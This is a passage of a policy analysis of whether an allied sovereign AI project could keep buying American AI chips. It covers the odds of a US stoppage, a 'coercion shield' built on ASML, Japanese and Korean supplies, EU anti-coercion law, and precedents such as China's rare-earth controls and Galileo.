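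The fear that export controls would encourage domestic chipmaking has protected chip sales to China, but it would do little to protect sales to Europe. Leicht thinks that Europeans who could not buy American chips would still have none of their own five years later. That is roughly right for Europe, though South Korea is closer to having its own supply.

Nvidia's influence would help more. The company could argue for selling to France without having to address a risk of diversion to China. But its influence seems to depend heavily on Huang's access to Trump and Lutnick, and after November 2026 a coalition would be unwise to rely on two or three friendships for half a trillion dollars of spending.

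**Doubt that the project would succeed** is probably its best protection at the start. Leicht expects Americans to assume that it will fail like earlier European attempts to catch up, and he told 80,000 Hours that by the time they change their minds, it might be too late to take anything back. That is true of chips already delivered, but the US could still block sales of the half that the project would not yet have bought after two years, unless the project bought much faster at the beginning, when Nvidia has the fewest chips to spare.

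A refusal on the first day therefore seems less likely than Leicht's "surely" implies. It would take an official who expected the project to succeed and could overcome a reluctant Commerce Department and an eager seller. A refusal seems quite likely in the third year, when officials could point to a nearly competitive model.

### Planning four years ahead

Suppose that in any year there is a chance p that Washington stops the project's chips. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one stoppage in four years is

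1 − (1 − p)⁴

A yearly chance of 10 per cent gives a 34 per cent chance over the whole project, and 20 per cent gives 59 per cent. Nobody can estimate p well, because no ally has placed an order like this, and p would also rise as the project improved. But the formula shows why a risk that looks tolerable in one year's budget can look bad over the whole project.

A short stoppage would still be expensive. Leicht budgets $65 billion for staff over four years, so three months of salaries would cost about $4 billion whether or not the researchers had new chips. Falling behind might cost much more. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that starting six months later would add at least $100 billion to the price, because the leaders would be further ahead and chips would be harder to find. On the crude assumption that a delay midway through the project would cost as much as one at the start, a three-month stoppage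 would add $50 billion.

The project could protect itself by buying early. At an even pace it would receive 62,500 chips a month, so staying six months ahead of schedule would require 375,000 extra chips. At $30,000 to $60,000 each, that is $11 billion to $23 billion of spending brought forward. The project could use the chips immediately if its data centres were ready, but it would own more of an older generation. Disagreement in Washington might also give it more time. About six months passed between Trump's first reported approval of action against diverters and the November rule. A similar delay would let an allied project receive another 375,000 chips.

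Unpredictable US policy would also make the money harder to raise. Leicht wants each member to pay its contribution on the first day, with no way to withdraw it, because Washington could otherwise tempt members to leave one at a time. A finance minister who knows that a letter from Washington to Nvidia could leave the data centres half empty will want to pay in stages. That would limit each country's losses but make leaving easier.

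Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he still prefers cooperation with the United States, but that he would change his mind if, for example, Washington restricted chips even for data centres in allied countries. However, those restrictions would make it hard for the coalition to buy chips for the project just when it had the strongest reason to start.

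## What the blocked states could do in return

A coalition that lost its American chips could refuse to sell the United States things that American chipmaking needs. Leicht calls this threat a "coercion shield" and thinks the project would collapse without it. China tried something similar with its rare earths in October 2025, and within weeks the United States agreed to suspend an export rule. American allies would find it harder, because most of the supplies that American AI firms would quickly miss come from Japan and South Korea, which Leicht doubts would join.

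### How the shield would work

If Washington cut off the supply of American chips, the coalition would stop supplying lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Leicht thinks this threat would be more credible than "the usual ASML bluster" because many governments would make it together. They would also aim it at Nvidia, which depends on these supplies more directly than the US government does, so Nvidia would have its own reason to lobby for the project.

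The coalition would ask only that sales continue. Leicht thinks that American officials who felt safely ahead would tolerate a project they didn't take seriously rather than endanger their own supply of chips. But they would start to take the project seriously once it came close to the frontier, so this protection would weaken just as a refusal to sell became more likely.

The plan depends on five assumptions:

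- The coalition controls supplies that American AI firms cannot quickly replace.
- Its governments have the legal power to withhold them.
- American firms would suffer before the project had lost too much time.
- Washington could not hit back harder.
- Nvidia would respond by lobbying for the project.

### What the coalition could withhold

The timings in this table are rough estimates.

| Supply | Main source | Would it join? | When American AI firms would feel the loss |
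|---|---|---|---|
| New extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | Netherlands (ASML) | Probably, with the EU | After a year or more |
| Servicing and parts for those machines | Netherlands (ASML) | Probably, with the EU | Within weeks or months |
| Mirrors for those machines | Germany (Zeiss) | Probably, with the EU | After more than a year |
| Light-sensitive chemicals | Japan | Doubtful | Within months |
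| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Doubtful | Within weeks or months |

If ASML stopped shipping new machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they had. A new machine takes months to install, and a chip then spends about three months in production. Suppose the output of AI chips would otherwise have grown by 50 per cent a year, and that growth stops one year after the last machine arrives. The share of output lost T years after the cut-off (for T above 1) is then

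1 − 1.5^−(T − 1)

That gives 18 per cent after 18 months and 33 per cent after two years. Over the same two years, a project buying at an even pace would have gone without 1.5 million chips, half its total. TSMC could also reduce the loss by switching machines from making phone chips to making AI chips.

Ending servicing of EUV machines would work faster than blocking new sales, because the machines need frequent attention and new parts. Press reports in 2024 said ASML could disable them remotely. Blocking mirror sales would add little leverage, since Zeiss sells the mirrors to ASML and the Dutch government could block exports of the finished machines more directly.

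Japanese companies make nearly all the photoresists, or light-sensitive chemicals, that EUV machines need, and these spoil, so factories cannot store them for long. Nvidia cannot finish a Blackwell chip without high-bandwidth memory, and the American supplier, Micron, is far too small to replace the two Korean suppliers. If Japan and South Korea joined, the coalition could threaten serious damage within months instead of having to rely mostly on ASML's engineers.

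A Dutch ban on exports to the United States would hurt Intel, Micron and TSMC's factory in Arizona, but it would do less harm to Nvidia, whose chips mostly come from Taiwan. To hurt Nvidia badly, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC in Taiwan, even though TSMC would have done nothing to the coalition and makes the chips the coalition wants to buy.

### What allied law allows

The Netherlands could refuse TSMC a machine, but it has no ready way to let TSMC use the machine for French customers and not for Nvidia. The United States deals with this kind of problem through its foreign direct product rule. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, which asks how far allies could match American controls on China, finds that none of them has a meaningful equivalent.

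Allies can usually require licences for particular goods. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in June 2023 to restrict chipmaking equipment, and Japan used a 1949 law to restrict 23 types of such equipment. To use Article 9 against the United States, the Dutch government would have to argue that losing access to AI chips endangered public security. That is arguable if frontier AI matters for defence, but the threat is very different from terrorism, the example given in the article.

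The EU also has no equivalent of the US Entity List, so to target a named American company it would have to use sanctions, which any member state can veto. CSIS found that the allies it surveyed control services only in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The ordinary legal basis is therefore weakest for restricting servicing, the European threat that would take effect fastest, although a government could still control spare parts as goods.

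Companies may also get around an ally's controls. In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. Delays in enforcing controls also give buyers time to stock up. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their equipment controls in March 2023 but did not enforce them until that summer and September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July of that year, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

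### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

One EU law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, 2023), could fill many of these gaps. It applies when another country uses or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state do something, or stop doing it. A refusal to supply chips that openly aimed to end the project would seem to qualify. The US government would say it was preventing the spread of a dangerous technology, and the EU would have to consider whether that concern was legitimate and internationally recognised.

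The EU could then restrict services and exports, including exports of goods already under export control. It could determine that coercion had occurred by qualified majority, which means 15 of its 27 members with at least 65 per cent of its population. The Netherlands would have no veto, but Germany, Italy, Poland and one smaller country could together block the decision. A committee of member states would also have to approve the countermeasures by the same majority.

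The procedure is slow:

| Step | Normal maximum |
|---|---|
| The Commission examines the American measure | 4 months |
| The Council decides whether it is coercion | 10 weeks |
| The Commission holds talks and assesses whether to respond | 6 months |
| Countermeasures take effect after approval | 3 months |
| Total | About 15 months |

The EU could move faster if its members agreed, and it could begin as soon as Washington made a threat. But Washington might send Nvidia a letter without warning. Over the full 15 months, the project would go without about 940,000 chips.

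The response must also be proportionate to the injury and avoid unnecessary harm to European companies, which counts against making ASML give up some of its largest customers. The Commission might prefer to exclude American cloud companies from public contracts, which would hurt them sooner and would not involve Taiwan. It can coordinate with Canada and Australia, but the instrument does not oblige them to act.

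In January 2026, after President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, the French president pressed the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Trump dropped the threat within days. The possibility of retaliation may have contributed, but so may falling markets and talks within NATO.

### How Washington could reply

If ASML refused to supply a customer, American export controls could not force it to sell, but they could make it hard for ASML to sell to anyone else. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego and could not complete any machine without them. Blocking exports of the light sources would also hurt Intel and TSMC, so the US government would probably prefer only to threaten it.

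BIS could also claim authority over the finished machines under its December 2024 rule, which it now uses only against China and a few other targets. If BIS extended the rule and dropped the Dutch exemption, ASML could face a Dutch ban on sales to American factories and a US ban on sales to European ones.

The President could use the Defense Production Act to order ASML's American subsidiary to service machines in American factories first. The company's engineers in the United States are subject to American law, and the machines are already installed.

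South Korea is more exposed because SK Hynix and Samsung need American equipment and software to make memory, and both also have factories in China. In 2025 BIS replaced the standing permission that let those factories receive American equipment with yearly licences. If Seoul threatened Nvidia's memory supply, its own companies would still depend on BIS to renew those licences.

### Would Nvidia lobby for the project?

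During a shortage, Nvidia has little to lose from a refusal, because other customers will take the chips. But losing supplies would be expensive, because every chip Nvidia fails to make is a lost sale. At $430 billion of data-centre sales a year, a 1 per cent cut in output would cost Nvidia $4.3 billion in sales, or about $3.2 billion in gross profit. A 10 per cent cut would cost $43 billion in sales, about as much as the project might spend with Nvidia in a year on the higher estimate. Nvidia might recover some of this by raising prices.

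So Leicht is probably right that the shield would get Nvidia's attention, but it is less clear what Nvidia would do next. It could ask Washington to let the project buy chips or to put pressure on the Dutch. The second request would be easier to make to officials who already disliked the project.

### China's rare earths and the Affiliates Rule

The best real test of this kind of pressure began on 29 September 2025, when BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. BIS added listed owners' stakes together, so the rule covered a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another. The rule also applied through chains of ownership. If a listed company owned half of firm A, and A owned half of firm B, then B was covered even though the listed company's indirect share was only a quarter.

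Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025) puts the number of Chinese companies affected by the rule at 20,000. In the Federal Register notice suspending the rule, BIS estimated that a year's pause would mean only 245 fewer licence applications. Many of the affected companies may never have bought controlled American goods, and others would presumably have given up on buying them.

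On 9 October China expanded its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that go into magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. It also added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to the Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The next day Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff on China and export controls on "all critical software".

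Chinese officials denied that they were retaliating. MOFCOM, the Chinese commerce ministry, called the controls a normal step to protect peace and prevent proliferation. But in the same answers, it complained about American measures over the previous 20 days and named the Affiliates Rule among them.

The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. MOFCOM listed the suspensions together in one point of its account of the agreement, and Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes the Chinese suspension as given in return for the American one. The link is fairly clear, although BIS mentioned neither China nor rare earths in its notice. But the rare earth controls may not have secured the American suspension by themselves. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a much larger bargain that included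 tariffs, soybeans, shipping and the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

China got a pause in a six-week-old rule, but the White House's list of American concessions doesn't mention AI chips. Better evidence that a country can bargain for chips comes from a few months earlier, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the return of H20 sales was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. But the H20 was a weak chip designed for China. China has never obtained Blackwells this way, and Leicht's coalition would be asking for 3 million of them.

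In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to that date without giving a substantive reason, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) points out. On 9 November China did the same for its rare-earth controls. It also extended a pause in its ban on supplying dual-use goods to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

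Ten days later BIS's rule on remote access took effect. The United States had imposed a new restriction on Chinese AI companies during the truce despite China's leverage, and China did not end the truce in response. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that on 24 November the Chinese government also extended its pause of a 2024 ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force. China may have thought the rule was not worth a trade war, or it may have been saving its response for the January talks.

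### Why allies are not in China's position

China had one government to make the decision and already had laws it could use to respond. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that added to the country's economic security powers, some of them modelled on American laws. China responded to the Affiliates Rule in ten days, while the EU's procedure allows four months for the first step.

Japan, South Korea and much of Europe, unlike China, also rely on American troops, and Australia is counting on American nuclear submarines. Leicht expects Washington to extend a dispute over the project into trade and security, where the allies have more to lose. In the summer of 2025 the EU prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them and accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports. In the joint statement that followed, the EU said it intended to buy at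 least $40 billion of American AI chips. A coalition could quote that statement if Washington later refused to sell the chips, but the tariff dispute does not suggest that European governments would hold out for long.

The members' interests also differ. The Netherlands would bear most of the cost of stopping ASML's sales, Germany would worry about its car exports, and Canada sends most of its exports to the United States. Washington could offer any of them a separate deal. Leicht doubts that Britain, for example, would turn down large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. During Trump's trip to Asia in October 2025, the White House announced separate arrangements with Malaysia, Cambodia, Thailand, Vietnam, Japan and South Korea.

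The Dutch have already seen how little control they might have. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, had a Chinese owner on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule covered it. The Dutch government took control of the company at the end of September 2025, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Within about two weeks, European carmakers were warning of shutdowns. China then promised to let the chips flow again as part of its deal with the United States. The case shows how quickly a supply cut can work when factories use up the product every day, which is truer of Korean memory chips than of Dutch lithography machines.

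### Coercion and the search for alternatives

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because new users want to connect where everyone else already does. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main cases is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service for banks, which cut off Iranian banks in 2012.

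"Weaponized Interdependence" argues that a state needs both a hub and institutions that can use it. This fits the difference between the United States and Europe quite well. ASML is as much a chokepoint as Nvidia, but BIS can quickly restrict a company's exports by sending it a letter, and the EU has nothing comparable.

Farrell and Newman also predict that states that suffer or fear coercion will try to leave the network or build alternatives. Leicht's project would be one such attempt. The French and Indian computer programmes were others, and had mixed results. The prediction applies to the shield too. If Europe withheld lithography machines, the United States would spend more on replacing them. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for lithography. A replacement for ASML's machines would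 probably take many years, but Europe's threat would weaken as the replacement got closer.

The most encouraging precedent is Galileo, the European satellite navigation system that Woodward and Rogoyski compare with sovereign AI. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to his NATO counterparts to object to it, partly because its signals might interfere with the American military's. The EU approved the project a few months later anyway. In 2004 the two sides agreed to change Galileo's signals so that the United States could jam them in a war zone without jamming its own. A coalition might hope for a similar compromise on AI, perhaps security rules for the model's weights in exchange for continued chip sales.

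Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, did not begin offering services until December 2016. Europe could wait because GPS kept working in the meantime, but an AI project without chips would fall further behind every month. Galileo also did not end Europe's dependence on American suppliers, since Europe had to use SpaceX rockets to launch four of the satellites in 2024.

### Using the leverage for access instead

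Leicht calls the shield "a highly risky bet" because it would commit some of the coalition's best leverage to protecting one project. He would rather use that leverage to secure access to American AI, at least under present conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiating access guarantees. Access should be easier to obtain than chips for a rival project, since American AI developers want foreign customers and would lobby for the deal. An agreement might require several months' notice before a cut-off or exempt hospitals and power companies, protections that allied businesses lacked in June.

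The case for using the leverage on chips instead is that access needs protecting for as long as a country depends on it. Washington could break its promise in an evening, and the EU would still have been examining the June order months after the order ended. Chips stay with the buyer after delivery, so the threat of retaliation would have to hold only until the project had bought enough of them. That would suit members who thought they could stay united for four years but not for twenty. But if they were wrong about the four years, the failed threat would leave them with neither the chips nor much goodwill to bargain for access.
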